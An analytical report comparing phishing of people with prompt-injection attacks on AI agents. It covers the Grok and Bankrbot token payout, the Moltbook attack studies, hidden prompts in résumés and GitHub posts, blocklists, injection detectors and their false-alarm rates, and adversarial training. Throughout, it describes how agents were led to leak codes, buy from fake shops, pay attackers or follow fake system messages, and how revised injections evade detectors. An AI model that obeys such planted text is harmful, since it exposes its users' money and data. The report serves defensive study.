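On 4 May 2026, a user of X got two AI systems to pay out cryptocurrency that the user had no right to. Grok, the chatbot that answers questions on X, had a cryptocurrency wallet linked to a trading bot called Bankrbot. According to the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1556*, the user asked Grok to translate a message containing a payment instruction and pass it on to Bankrbot. Bankrbot treated Grok's public reply as authorization and transferred 3 billion DRB tokens from Grok's wallet.

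| Record | Value of the tokens | What happened to the money |
|---|---|---|
| AI Incident Database | About $200,000 | The recipient reportedly sold the tokens; linked funds were "later returned or converted" |
| OECD | $150,000–$200,000 in the summary, about $155,000–$180,000 in the explanation | No information |

The second record is the OECD's *AI Prompt Injection Exploit Drains Grok-Linked Crypto Wallet*. Neither record gives the share of the money that came back, so the final loss is unknown. Both are limited as evidence because the AI Incident Database's account relies on two press articles and repeatedly uses the word "reportedly", and an AI system wrote the OECD's text.

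Bankrbot acted on words from Grok's account that a stranger had supplied. People make a similar mistake. When a criminal took over the Canadian recruiter's Facebook account, her friends trusted the messages the criminal sent from it. Bankrbot's attacker didn't need to take over Grok's account, because Grok would repeat a stranger's words on request. Twitter users had exploited the same weakness in a remote-jobs bot in 2022, but that bot could only tweet.

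The attack also skipped the spreading stage, because anyone on X can write to Grok directly.

Agents run by the platforms can also put users at risk. Hutchinson (2026), in *Hackers continue to exploit Meta’s AI agents*, reported that hackers had tricked Meta's AI chatbot into giving them control of Instagram profiles, and that this still seemed possible after Meta had worked on a fix. A phisher normally has to deceive an account's owner, but these hackers tricked the platform's software instead, so even an owner who had never used an AI agent could lose a profile.

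### Moltbook, a network for agents

Moltbook opened in late January 2026 as a Reddit-style site for AI agents. People are not supposed to post there themselves, but they can set up agents to post. Nearly every reader should therefore be an agent, so the site is an obvious place to look for attacks on agents.

In *Agents in the Wild*, Zhang, Mei and colleagues (2026) analysed 137,485 posts and 345,580 comments written by 27,269 agents in the site's first days. They searched for word patterns associated with different attacks and found 15,915 matches. They classed 61.5% of these as API injection, which involves the interfaces programs use to send each other commands, 31.9% as social engineering and only 3.7% as prompt injection. Posts containing attacks had an average score of 309.3, six times the 51.3 average for other posts. They conclude that the most effective attacks are social rather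 than technical, and that the site's ranking system amplifies them.

There is only weak evidence that social engineering is more common than prompt injection on Moltbook, or that it is more successful. If both claims are right, Moltbook strongly supports the comparison with phishing.

#### Counting attacks by keyword

How common prompt injection appears relative to social engineering depends heavily on which patterns are searched for. The 3.7% share amounts to about 590 prompt injections. In an appendix, the same researchers report a separate search for attempts to manipulate agents, including familiar prompt injection phrases. It found 5,105 matches, almost the same as the number for social engineering (about 5,080).

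The study's examples also raise doubts. Its main example of prompt injection is a post about a flaw in Moltbook's voting system, with code that exploited it. The post may have been harmful, but the code attacked the website rather than a model. The main examples of social engineering are essays that urge agents to free themselves from human control. These might weaken an agent's safeguards, but unlike phishing messages, they don't ask for a password or a payment.

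A keyword search for prompt injection can produce many false alarms on a site where people often discuss security. Before choosing their final method, Nakibly and Babo searched one month of GitHub posts for 3,721 phrases typical of prompt injection. After they removed the obvious irrelevant matches, 123 remained, and 116 of those were false alarms. Many were ordinary English that happened to match, or reports that quoted an attack to warn about it. Moltbook's agents also discuss security often. Zhang, Mei and colleagues counted 13.6% of posts as touching on security and attacks.

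#### Scores and repeated comments

A few posts account for much of the gap in scores. The four highest-scoring posts on the site all counted as attacks, and together they scored about 2.8 million. That is more than half the combined score of all attack posts, which was at most 4.9 million because there were at most 15,915 of them. Without the top four, the average score of an attack post would be at most 136, which is 2.6 times the average for other posts rather than six times.

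The top scores are also hard to believe. The leading post scored 730,718, which is 27 times the number of agents in the study. Accounts that never posted could have added votes, but so could the reported voting flaw, which apparently allowed many votes at once. The study doesn't show that anyone used the flaw on these posts. Still, a score that software can inflate is weak evidence of how many agents found a post persuasive.

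Attack posts received 2.1 times as many comments on average, a measure that doesn't depend on votes. But the accounts behind three of the top four posts also wrote about 65,000 comments together, nearly a fifth of all those in the study. More than half of all comments were exact copies of others, and one appeared 10,637 times.

Zhang, Mei and colleagues found signs of coordination, such as numbered names or identical posts, in 13.7% of the accounts. One operation posted the same text about creating cryptocurrency tokens 2,411 times under 136 names. Brach, Beltoft and colleagues (2026), in *The Moltbook Files*, found a similar concentration of activity in a larger collection from the site's first 12 days. In that collection, 16,419 agents wrote 2.2 million comments, and some accounts wrote thousands of posts each.

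#### What the 4.9% measures

Zhang, Mei and colleagues also classified the replies to attack posts. They judged 4.9% compliant and 7.5% defensive (for example, warning others). Another 17.0% discussed the post as an interesting philosophical idea.

The 4.9% is a share of the replies, not an attack success rate. It leaves out every agent that read a post without replying. An agent could also agree in its reply but not act, or carry out an instruction without replying. Because so many comments were copied, some of the compliant replies may have come from accounts that would have posted the same words under any post.

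#### Other counts of the same site

Two more studies searched Moltbook for harmful content and reached quite different figures.

| Study | Material | Method | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang, Mei and colleagues | 483,065 posts and comments | Word patterns | 15,915 matches for attacks, or 3.3% if no item matched twice |
| 10a Labs | 228,684 posts | A language model, with expert review of the most serious cases | 18.28% harmful, including 1.48% malicious |
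| Keane | 137,014 posts and comments | Keywords, adjusted after manual review of a sample | 10.07% prompt injection |

In *When Agents Talk*, the security company 10a Labs (2026) counted insults and manipulative rhetoric as "harmful" and warned that its manipulation category probably included too many posts. The 1.48% figure is more informative because a cybersecurity specialist checked the posts that the model had flagged as malicious. That category contained 3,378 posts. Some tried to obtain the keys to an agent's accounts. Others urged agents to install untrusted add-ons, run commands on their owners' computers or send their traffic through a stranger's server. Such posts resemble phishing much more than essays about freedom do.

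A small number of attackers may have been behind many of the malicious posts. Two accounts wrote all the posts in the largest group, which promoted a trading scam. Two spam campaigns on 31 January, probably by a single operator, produced 7,179 posts, including almost 5,000 in one minute. If the language model flagged all of them as harmful, that operator was responsible for about a sixth of the site's harmful posts. One of the campaigns used a fake system message to try to make agents vote for and follow its accounts.

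*Measuring AI-to-AI Prompt Injection in the Wild* (Keane, 2026) contradicts Zhang, Mei and colleagues on the role of social engineering. In a first sample of 47,735 items, Keane classed only 7.7% of the injections as social engineering and 65.2% as attempts to give the agent a new identity. The two studies define their categories differently, so the disagreement may be due more to the labels than to what attackers do. Keane's figures also need care, because the stated injection rate for the first sample is 18.85% but the published counts give 8.8%.

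None of the three studies shows how many agents were harmed. 10a Labs says it measured exposure, not compromise. It also notes that people could post through agents' accounts, so some of the attackers and apparent victims may have been human. The studies do establish that agents can encounter attempts to steal their keys during ordinary use of a lightly moderated site.

Some agents disclosed secrets without being attacked. Brach and colleagues found access keys, passwords and recovery phrases for cryptocurrency wallets in public posts. A thief who can read these secrets has less reason to trick an agent into revealing them.

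### What attackers stand to gain

Google expects attackers to weigh the effort and risk of an attack against what they could gain, as they do with other crimes. Its researchers argue that injection used to be difficult and that a compromised AI system could often do little for the attacker. Both conditions are changing, because attackers can use AI to automate their work and agents can now do more.

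A simple formula shows what matters to someone who plants a post:

expected profit = agents that read it × chance of complying × value of each success − cost

If each of the nine successes in the earlier worked example were worth $10, the attacker would earn $90 before costs. If better training cut the compliance rate from 1% to 0.1%, the income would fall to $9. A single success involving Grok and Bankrbot was worth at least $150,000. An attacker may therefore earn more by finding one agent with valuable access than by planting comments for thousands of agents that can only summarise pages. The attacks on GitHub fit this pattern, since more than half targeted a specific agent and the most common aim was to steal its secrets.

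Attackers also do better when they know that an AI system will read what they write. Job applicants often know this. *1% of resumes contain hidden prompts to trick AI hiring tools* (Nordqvist, 2026) reports a study of 200,000 résumés, 1% of which contained hidden instructions to hiring software. On GitHub, only 16 posts per million contained any hidden text for AI agents, and most of that text was harmless. Hidden text was therefore about 600 times as common in the résumés. Applicants have to send a résumé anyway, so adding a hidden line risks little and may get them an interview. Someone who plants a comment on Reddit usually can't be sure that any agent will open the thread.

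Phishing people still pays well, so criminals have little need to switch to agents, but they can target both. A fake support page can take a password from a person or an agent, and a criminal who has already built one can add text for agents with almost no extra work. Attacks on agents could therefore spread quickly through existing phishing operations, without any sign that phishers are giving up on people.

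The maker of an agent may block an attack for all its customers with a single update. This risk gives attackers less reason to spend months developing an attack on one product, but it matters less for an attack that takes an afternoon.

### Signs that phishers have moved to agents

Finding an injection doesn't show that a phisher wrote it, since its author may be a prankster, a researcher or a site owner who dislikes AI.

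| Sign | What has been seen |
|---|---|
| Many accounts planting posts that seek money or secrets | 19 attempts to steal secrets on GitHub, four requests for secrets on the open web, a few attempted payment frauds, and key theft attempts on Moltbook |
| The same attack in many places | Shared templates on the open web, mostly for disruption, and floods of posts on Moltbook |
| Attackers revising an attack to get past defences | One GitHub attacker who filed a request a second time in disguised form |
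| Growth over time | A 32% rise in Google's malicious category over three months, but no clear trend on GitHub |
| Losses that investigators can trace to a post | The payment by Bankrbot |

The last sign would be the strongest, and Bankrbot's payment is the only clear example of it in these studies and records. Brave stole a login code through Comet, but as a demonstration on its own accounts. There is evidence of people trying to attack agents through content anyone can post, and of one large theft, but not of a steady criminal trade like the one phishing supports.

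Such a trade could exist on a small scale without leaving much evidence. A person who types a password into a fake page may later remember doing it, but if an agent enters the password while fixing a printer, its user may learn only that someone has broken into the account, and report an ordinary hack. The best record would be the agent's log of the pages it read and the forms it filled in, which the user may never open.

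## Filtering sources: blocklists, reputation and moderation

Many defences against phishing check where a message, link or post comes from before anyone reads it, and block it or attach a warning if the source looks bad. Some of these filters protect agents about as well as they protect people, but others fail because an attacker can plant a misleading comment on a well-known site that the user wants the agent to read.

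### Filters that protect people

Email has some of the strictest sender checks. The server that receives a message can check whether the domain in the sender's address has authorised the server that sent it. This makes it hard for a stranger to send mail from a bank's exact address, although they can still register a similar domain or hijack a real account. An agent that reads its user's inbox benefits too, because the checks run before the message reaches the inbox.

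Browsers check addresses against blocklists such as Google Safe Browsing and warn the user of a match. The lists that Grier and colleagues studied on Twitter in 2010 were days or weeks late. *Catch Me (On Time) If You Can* (2019) found that Google's list was still erratic in 2017. The median delay between the first tweet of a link to phishing or a similar scam and its listing was about seven days in October and close to zero in November.

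Platforms run their own link checks. According to X's *Our approach to blocking links*, the company identifies harmful links using information from security companies, other firms and non-profit groups, its own tools, and posts that users report. X blocks a link or shows a warning, depending partly on how certain it is that the link is harmful. Checking a link only once can miss harmful content. *Detecting Malicious Content on Facebook* (2015) found harmful posts still online and suggested that Facebook might not rescan a post after letting it through.

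### Thirty-five phishing links on five apps

In *An Exploratory Study of Malicious Link Posting on Social Media Applications*, Hassan, Jameel and Bashir (2023) tested whether popular platforms stop known phishing links. They created test accounts on the top five apps in the social category of Google's app store, including Twitter, Facebook, Instagram and Mastodon. Over three months, they tried to post 35 links from PhishTank, a public database of phishing pages. If an app blocked a link, they tried again with a shortened version that redirected to the same page.

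| App | Original links blocked | Shortened links blocked |
|---|---|---|
| Twitter | 30 of 35 | 14 of 30 |
| Facebook | 3 of 35 | 1 of 3 |
| The other three | None | Not tried |

The links came from a public database, so every app could have looked them up. Facebook, Instagram and Mastodon showed warnings on some links they didn't block. Even on Twitter, more than half of the links it had blocked got through when a redirect disguised them.

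Hassan and colleagues reposted the study online in July 2026, but the results date from 2023 or earlier. Twitter has since become X, so the Twitter result of 30 out of 35 may no longer hold. The test posts had few viewers, and the researchers did not check later whether the platforms had removed any of them.

When a platform refuses to publish a link, the link can't reach agents or people, so this filter protects both equally. A warning is less dependable because it stops an agent only if the agent sees and heeds it. An agent that takes an address from a page's text and opens it directly may never see the platform's warning.

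### Blocklists in the agent's browser

Agents can also use the blocklists in browsers if the browser's maker has switched them on. In 2025 the browser security company LayerX opened 100 recently reported phishing pages in five browsers. Microsoft Edge blocked 54% of them, Google Chrome 47% and the AI browser Dia 46%. The AI browsers Comet and Genspark blocked only 7% each, because of faulty security certificates rather than a blocklist. LayerX concluded that neither used Google's blocklist.

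Guardio's *Scamlexity*, a report from another security company, says that Google's list was active in Comet. Both companies sell protection against phishing, and neither account settles how Comet was set up. Guardio's own test shows why a list isn't enough even if it is active. Its researchers built a fake Walmart shop, too new to be on Google's list, and asked Comet to buy an Apple Watch there. Iqbal's *What It Is, Not What It Says* (2026) reports that in some runs the agent filled in the saved address and card details and completed the purchase within seconds. Comet carried on despite many signs that the shop was fake. iTnews' *AI browsers fall for scams and phishing, security researchers say* reports that Guardio argues agents should use checks on a site's address and reputation when deciding what to do.

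A blocklist's delay may matter less for agents that arrive through search, because these agents keep opening old threads long after most people have clicked. Suppose an attacker posts a phishing link in a new comment on an old thread, agents open the thread at a steady rate for the next year, and the link gets onto a blocklist after seven days. The list would then cover 358 of the 365 days, or 98% of the agents' visits. The benefit shrinks if the attacker keeps moving the fake page to new addresses, which LayerX says phishers increasingly do.

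A blocklist of harmful sites cannot stop an attack that only requires the agent to read text on a legitimate site. In Brave's first attack on Comet, the agent visited only Reddit, Perplexity and Gmail, none of which belongs on such a list.

### Allowing or blocking a whole site

A domain list names the websites that an agent may or may not open. According to the survey *The Attack and Defense Landscape of Agentic AI* (2026), web agents commonly have such lists, but people maintain them by hand and their coverage is incomplete. A larger problem with social platforms is that a domain list can only allow or block a site such as Reddit as a whole.

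Anthropic's browser agent, Claude in Chrome, can't open adult or piracy sites and must ask before it opens financial ones, according to Anthropic's *Use Claude in Chrome safely*. The August 2025 pilot blocked financial sites by default too, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's new Claude extension runs in Google Chrome*. The categories that Anthropic names do not include social platforms, but it advises users to avoid unfamiliar sites and "those containing user-generated content from unknown sources", which describes Reddit, X and most forums. Companies can also limit the agent to approved sites.

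Following that advice would also remove useful pages. Judging by Zhang and colleagues' figures, blocking Reddit alone would have removed between 9% and 16% of the pages that their research agents retrieved. The loss would be greatest for questions such as how to fix an old printer, where the only good answer may be in a forum thread.

*Architecting Security for Agentic Capabilities in Chrome* (Parker, 2025) describes a component that reads no web content and decides, for each task, which sites are relevant to the user's request. The design separates sites that Chrome's agent may only read from those where it may also click and type, although the first version kept a single list for both. Chrome doesn't show the model embedded frames from unrelated sites, which include many adverts, so it can keep out a harmful advert that a person would see. But if the user asks about a Reddit thread, Reddit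 counts as relevant and the filter lets every comment through. Google still described this as its design in August 2026 (Berschadski, *Future Mode Part 2*).

Redirects weaken domain lists just as they weakened the link checks in Hassan and colleagues' study. OpenAI's *Keeping your data safe when an AI agent clicks a link* (2026) explains that a link can start on a trusted site and forward the agent to an attacker's, and that strict lists cause so many warnings that users learn to click through them without thinking. OpenAI therefore checks the exact address. An agent can open a page automatically only if a separate crawler, with no access to users' conversations, has already found that address on the public web. Otherwise the agent must look for another site or the user must approve the link.

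This check stops one kind of theft, in which planted text makes an agent put private data into a web address and send it to the attacker's site. An address containing a user's email address is unlikely to exist anywhere else, so the check catches it. But a public Reddit thread with a planted comment would pass, as would a fake shop that the crawler had already visited. OpenAI says the check does not make a page's content trustworthy.

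### Knowing who wrote the comment

A finer filter would accept or reject each comment based on its author, rather than the site as a whole. People do this when they check a profile or avoid links from strangers. An agent searching for a printer fix can't avoid strangers, because they wrote almost everything in the threads it reads.

An agent could still consider an account's age, history and votes, but only if it can tell which account wrote which words, and the text it receives may not show this. Iqbal proposes INTACT, a system that tracks which party's code created or changed each part of a page. On 1,270 real pages, it attributed 2.3 times as many parts to outside parties as the browser did. However, it treats whatever the site itself delivers as trusted, and Reddit's own servers deliver Reddit's comments. INTACT would therefore record a stranger's comment as Reddit's own text, although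 it also limits what any one part of a page can make the agent do.

Two other systems that Iqbal describes come closer to what a forum needs. Untrusted Content Masking has the site's owner or a language model label the parts of a page that hold untrusted content. Prismata has a language model work out whether the site's developer, its users or an outside party wrote each part. Both then restrict the untrusted parts. One wrong label raised the attack success rate against Untrusted Content Masking from 0% to 6%, close to the 8% for a defence that relied on a prompt. A forum could supply reliable labels itself, since it knows which text its users wrote. But nearly all the useful text on a forum comes from users, so an agent that masked it would have little left to read.

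Labels would let an agent filter comments by reputation. Data from Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, suggest that this would catch only some attacks.

| Group of posts on Moltbook | Posts | Accounts | Average upvotes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Links to cryptocurrency scams | 112 | 112 | 0.02 |
| Phishing for cryptocurrency wallets | 68 | 62 | 0.53 |
| Testing the theft of access keys | 100 | 85 | 2.65 |
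| Fake trading signals | 207 | 2 | 1.75 |

*When Agents Talk* reports 207 posts with fake trading signals, all from two accounts, and 112 posts with scam links, each from a different account. Blocking the two accounts would have removed all the fake signals, but blocking accounts would have been useless against the scam links. The scam posts had about two upvotes in total, so a filter requiring at least one upvote would have removed nearly all of them. The same filter would probably have let through many of the posts about stealing keys.

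A higher threshold would exclude much useful material. An agent that required 20 upvotes would lose four fifths of the cited Reddit posts in Loktionova's data, and an attacker with several accounts could still upvote a planted post. Account age is also an unreliable guide, since many of the hidden attacks on GitHub came from accounts that were years old.

### Moderators and text written for machines

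Removing a planted comment protects every later reader, whether human or machine, and costs an agent nothing useful. The difficulty is finding the comment.

Platforms depend partly on users to report harmful posts, but users can't report text they can't see, and agents often ignore it without alerting anyone. Most of the hidden attacks that Nakibly and Babo found on GitHub were still online at least 41 days after they were posted.

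Moderators may also miss an attack in visible text, because they mostly look for harm to people. They may take an instruction to AI agents for a joke, and a false tip about a printer looks like ordinary bad advice. A comment with no insult, threat or suspicious link may not break any rule they enforce.

### Detectors for planted instructions

Source filters let through comments on permitted sites, so agent developers also filter content. An injection classifier is a program that estimates whether a page contains instructions meant to hijack an agent. For people, the closest counterpart is a spam filter that checks a message's text as well as its sender.

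In Chrome, a classifier checks every page the agent sees and can prevent actions based on content it flags, though Parker says it can't catch everything. Google also tests the agent with simulated attacks, prioritising social media posts and adverts because these can reach many users. *Google Workspace's continuous approach to mitigating indirect prompt injections* (Gavish, 2026) says that Google tests its office apps against the same set of attacks with and without each defence, but doesn't give the results.

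In Anthropic's August 2025 pilot, new safeguards cut the attack success rate from 23.6% to 11.2%, The Decoder reported. That November, the rate on an internal test was about 1%, which Anthropic still called a "meaningful risk". Anthropic later replaced that test with a harder one, and *Claude in Chrome is generally available* gives the company's results from August 2026.

| Model | No extra safeguards | With safeguards | Safeguards used |
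|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 17.6% | 16.7% | Probes that scan content, as of November 2025 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 3.8% | 0% | Newer probes, plus a classifier that checks each action |

The 2025 probes lowered the attack success rate by less than one percentage point. Better models helped much more, since Opus 5 resisted most attacks without safeguards. The newer safeguards stopped the rest, but one of them checks what the agent is about to do rather than what it has read, so the figures don't show how much the content filter contributed. With the same safeguards, 0.3% of attacks succeeded against Claude Fable 5, all in cases that Anthropic considered low in severity.

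Attackers can also work around a fixed filter. According to *Building Browser Agents* (2025), they can write injections that look safe to a classifier or that attack the classifier itself.

### False alarms

A detector that flags every page would catch every attack, so a catch rate means little without the false alarm rate. *BrowseSafe++* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a study by researchers at Perplexity and Purdue University, measured both. The researchers collected pages that a deployed browser agent had read over about a year and selected those with planted instructions. They rewrote the surrounding text to protect privacy and made a copy of each page without the planted instructions. They then tested 16 existing models and their own small detector, BrowseSafe-Guard, on 9,175 pairs of pages.

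The table shows results for HTML pages. The catch rates can be calculated from the published accuracy and false alarm rates because the test used equal numbers of attacked and clean pages.

| Detector | Attacked pages caught | Clean pages wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|
| BrowseSafe-Guard | 98% | 1.4% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 97% | 14.3% |
| GPT-5.5 | 98% | 21.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 99% | 25.3% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 80% | 4.0% |
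| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 98% | 66.9% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 11% | 1.4% |

If a research agent opened 50 clean pages, GPT-6 Astra would wrongly flag about seven and BrowseSafe-Guard fewer than one. BrowseSafe-Guard, a small detector, had an advantage because its training pages came from the same collection. It did worse on other formats, wrongly flagging 7.4% of clean pages in Markdown, a simple text format.

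Real use also produces many false alarms. The deployed agent's classifier flagged about 603,000 pages. The researchers added other pages that matched suspicious phrases, removed duplicates, and used three large models to check the remaining pages for injections. This confirmed injections on 58,036 pages. Even if the classifier had flagged all of these, at most about 11% of its distinct flagged pages would have been real attacks by this standard.

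Pages that discuss prompt injection are especially likely to cause false alarms, as Google found when it scanned the open web. *InjecGuard* (2024) traced part of the problem to single words. Two leading detectors had learned to treat "ignore" as a sign of an attack, and flagged a harmless sentence that contained it. *Safety Reconstructed* (2026) tested several newer detectors on harmless prompts with up to three such trigger words. Two raised no false alarms, while Granite flagged 1.8% of prompts with one trigger word and 10.6% of those with three. An agent that used Granite could have trouble reading a forum about computer security.

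False alarms would be an even bigger problem for a platform that scanned every post. If one post in 3.3 million contained an attack, as on GitHub, a detector that wrongly flagged 1.35% of harmless posts would raise about 45,000 false alarms for each real attack. A platform could scan only hidden text, as Nakibly and Babo did, but would then miss attacks in visible comments.

### Injections that detectors miss

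Detectors with high catch rates on collected injections may catch fewer once attackers adapt. Chen and colleagues replayed injections from their collection against seven agents, and at most 4% succeeded. When an automated attacker could revise each injection up to 64 times in response to the agent's behaviour, the success rate rose to 31% against Claude Sonnet 5, 65% against GPT-5.5 and 79–95% against the other five. This part of the study tested the agents rather than the detectors, but a detector trained on old attacks also has to recognise revised ones.

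Syros and colleagues tested several existing detectors on attacks found by their automated system. Most did poorly on the pages as the agent saw them. Some did better when given only the planted text, detecting up to 60% of the attacks, but in practice a filter has to find that text among everything else on the page.

Models can also follow attacks that they are able to recognise. Chen and colleagues asked 15 models to classify pages, and separately to carry out tasks on them. In 74% of the cases where a model followed an injection, the same model had flagged that page when asked to look for attacks. Claude Sonnet 5 both flagged and followed the injection on 20% of pages, compared with 2% for GPT-5.5. An agent's maker can have the model check a page for attacks as a separate step, before the agent starts work on it.

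### Lies without instructions

Detectors find blunt commands more reliably than subtle ones. When Chen and colleagues converted pages from HTML to Markdown, the detection rate fell by four percentage points for attacks that told a model to ignore earlier instructions, but by 14–16 points for attacks that tried to change the agent's role or preferences, or offered it a supposed new tool. The researchers kept only pages that tried to redirect an agent from its task, so every attack was an instruction. Their results therefore don't show how well a detector would catch a false claim that contains no instruction.

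Such claims are harder to detect because their wording can be ordinary. Suppose a comment says that a printer's manufacturer has moved its support page, and links to the new address. A classifier that sees only the page can't tell whether this is helpful information or a dangerous falsehood. OpenAI says that filters usually miss fully developed attacks because spotting them amounts to detecting a lie, often without the necessary context. In *Voluntary Servitude* (2026), text posing as an honest warning in product reviews swayed three of four deployed browser agents more than planted instructions did.

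### Which filters carry over

Source filtering partly carries over from phishing to agents. Email checks, link checks, blocklists and the removal of posts keep harmful content away from the reader, and they work much the same whether the reader is a person or a machine. Domain lists, vote thresholds and masking also work for agents, but they discard good advice along with bad. An agent reading posts from strangers can't rely on knowing the sender, and address checks don't catch harmful comments on sites the agent is allowed to read.

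The difference is clearest when one applies the filters to particular attacks.

| Attack | Blocklist of addresses | Blocking the platform | Injection detector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden Reddit comment that made Comet leak a login code | No help, since every site was genuine | Works, but the user wanted that thread | Could catch it |
| Reddit post that led an agent to a fake refrigerator shop | Works only after someone reports the shop | Works, but the agent loses Reddit | Could catch the instruction in the post |
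| Message that made Grok and Bankrbot pay out tokens | No help, since it needed no link | Impossible, since both systems work on X | Unclear, since Grok was answering the attacker directly |
| False advice in a comment, with no link or instruction | No help | Works, but the agent loses the forum | Unlikely to catch it |

Removing the comment would stop the false advice without cutting the agent off from the forum, but a moderator would first have to know the advice was false.

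## User training and its counterpart for agents

Many employers train their staff to recognise phishing, because some lures get past every filter and only the reader can then stop them. In embedded training, the most common method, staff receive a harmless imitation of a phishing email. Anyone who clicks its link lands on a page that explains the mistake and gives advice. An agent can't take a course like this, so it may seem to lack this defence. How much it loses depends on how well the training works on people.

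### Two large experiments with employees

*Understanding the Efficacy of Phishing Training in Practice* (Ho, Mirian and colleagues, 2025) reports a study of 19,789 employees of UC San Diego Health, a large medical centre. The centre randomly assigned them to a control group or to one of four training groups of about 3,950 people each. Over eight months in 2023, each employee received one imitation phishing email a month, from a set of ten. People in the training groups who clicked on an email saw a training page, which was either static or interactive and gave either general advice or advice about that email. People in the control group saw only an error page.

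Averaged over the ten emails, 13.8% of the control group clicked, compared with 12.0% of the training groups. After allowing for differences between the emails and months, the researchers estimated that training lowered the odds of clicking by 9.5% (95% confidence interval 5.0–13.7%). This benefit was small, and the choice of email mattered far more. Only 1.8% of people clicked on a message about their Outlook password, but 30.8% clicked on one about the vacation policy. By the eighth month, 56% of employees had clicked at least once. The centre's compulsory annual security course made no detectable difference. People who had just finished it clicked about as often as those who had taken it a year earlier.

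An earlier experiment, *Phishing in Organizations* (Lain, Kostiainen and Čapkun, 2021), found that training did harm. A company sent up to eight imitation phishing emails to each of more than 14,000 employees over 15 months, and half of the employees saw a training page after a mistake. The group with training performed 2,730 dangerous actions, such as entering a password or enabling macros in an attachment, which was 27% more than the 2,155 in the group without it. The page may have wrongly reassured people. Of those who remembered it in a later survey, 43% said that seeing it had made them feel safe, and 40% said that the company was protecting them from bad emails.

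Warnings worked much better than training in the same experiment. Some employees saw a notice above each imitation email warning that the email looked suspicious. They performed 998 dangerous actions with a short notice and 893 with a detailed one, compared with 2,994 for employees who saw no notice. But the company put these notices only on its own imitation emails, so some people may have learned that a notice meant a test.

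### Why other studies found larger benefits

Most earlier research supports training. Ho and colleagues cite laboratory experiments in which volunteers became better at recognising phishing and remembered what they had learned for at least several days. They also cite Siadati and colleagues, who analysed eight months of training at a company with 19,000 employees and concluded that it helped people spot persuasive emails. Kweon and colleagues found that, among 7,089 organisations in Korea, those that spent more time on security training had fewer security incidents.

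These results are weaker evidence than those from the two experiments. Organisations that train more may also spend more on other defences. Some of the field studies showed only that clicks fell over time, which could happen if the later emails were less convincing. Laboratory volunteers also pay more attention than employees do. In one laboratory study they spent 15 minutes on the training, whereas more than half the training sessions at UC San Diego Health ended within ten seconds.

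The best evidence for a larger benefit comes from employees there who finished an interactive lesson. Their odds of clicking on a later email were 19% lower than those of employees who received one but did not finish it. This difference could arise without any learning if careful people are more likely to finish lessons, but people who finished a static page did no better than those who left it, which counts against that explanation. Even if interactive lessons help, employees completed fewer than a quarter of them.

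Two other studies suggest that the lessons themselves do little. In *Content, Nudges and Incentives* (2024), a follow-up by Lain and others, training slightly reduced failures, but so did an email that merely warned of consequences for failing the next test. Litvak (2026), in *The System Prompt Is the Attack Surface*, cites a trial of 12,511 employees by Rozema and Davis, where neither lectures nor interactive lessons had a statistically significant effect. Much of the benefit of training may come from reminding people that phishing exists. A developer can put such a reminder in the instructions that an agent's model receives with every task.

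### Training a model on attacks

Agent makers can also train the model itself on attacks. OpenAI's *GPT-Red* (2026) describes how the company trains an attacker model and several defender models together by reinforcement learning, a method that makes rewarded behaviour more likely.

OpenAI trained an attacker model, GPT-Red, through exercises against defender models. Each exercise specified what the attacker controlled, such as the body of an email or a banner on a web page, and what counted as a successful attack. The attacker tried an injection, observed the response and revised its attempt. It earned a reward for causing a failure, while a defender earned one for resisting the attack and completing the user's task. Defenders had to complete the task because a model that refused every request would be hard to attack but useless. As the defenders improved, the attacker had to find stronger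 and more varied attacks. After this training, OpenAI used GPT-Red to generate injections for training GPT-5.6.

The effect appears to be large. One type of direct attack, in which the attacker writes to the model rather than planting text for it to find, worked more than 95% of the time on GPT-5.1 but less than 10% of the time on GPT-5.6 Sol. Sol failed on only 0.05% of all GPT-Red's direct injections, and OpenAI found no loss in the model's other abilities. By comparison, user training at UC San Diego Health reduced clicks by only about an eighth.

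The comparison favors the model, though, because the 0.05% was measured with the same attacker that OpenAI used to train it. That is a bit like testing employees with emails from their own training course. GPT-5.6 also differs from GPT-5.1 in more than its training against injection. In *FrontierBreach*, a benchmark from the security company PromptArmor, indirect attacks on GPT-5.6 Sol during long office tasks succeeded in 33.3% of cases. The tests differ, so the two figures don't contradict each other, but they show that a model's success against one attacker can reveal little about how it will do against another.

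Companies also use automated attackers to find weaknesses in agents that customers already use. OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) describes how the company does this for its browser agent, aiming to patch flaws before criminals exploit them.

### What the latest injection results cover

An attack success rate is hard to interpret without knowing the number of attempts. VentureBeat reported Anthropic's February 2026 results for Claude Opus 4.6 as an agent operating a computer through its screen. Without extra safeguards, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time. By the 200th attempt, the attacker had succeeded at least once in 78.6% of cases without the safeguards and 57.1% with them. In a restricted coding environment, all 200 attempts against the same model failed.

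These figures also show that the failures clustered. If every attempt had an independent 17.8% chance, the chance of at least one success in *k* attempts would be

1 − (1 − 0.178)ᵏ

If every attempt had the same independent chance of success, the success rate would reach 79% at the eighth attempt and practically 100% long before the 200th. Repeated attempts helped less in the actual test, where the rate was still below 79% after 200. Some cases must therefore have been easy for the attacker and others very hard.

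Newer Claude models do much better. Anthropic reported that, in its agent safety tests, Opus 5 improved most over Opus 4.8 in resisting injection. According to The Decoder, no attack succeeded against Opus 5 as a browser agent in 129 test scenarios. If those scenarios were a random sample, the true success rate could be as high as 2.8%. On a broader test of indirect injection by the security company Gray Swan, the attacker's success rate after 15 attempts was 5.5% against Opus 4.8, 2.0% against Opus 5 and 2.8% against Claude Fable 5.

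According to *GPT-6 Sol Scores 97.13% on Indirect Injection Defense* (Cross, 2026), OpenAI reported in October 2026 that GPT-6 Sol was 99.99% robust to direct injection and 97.13% robust to indirect injection. The model failed about once in 10,000 times on the direct test and once in 35 on the indirect test. The indirect score is the relevant one here because a planted post can only be an indirect injection.

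*FrontierBreach* is useful because it tests models from several companies on the same attacks. PromptArmor took realistic office tasks, such as analysing a bond portfolio, and added attacks based on ones its researchers had found in real products. The attacker's aims included stealing data and installing ransomware.

| Model | Attack success rate | 95% margin of error (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
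| Gemini 4 Carbon | 2.4% | ±2.2 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 4.3% | ±2.9 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 7.6% | ±3.8 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 10.0% | ±4.2 |
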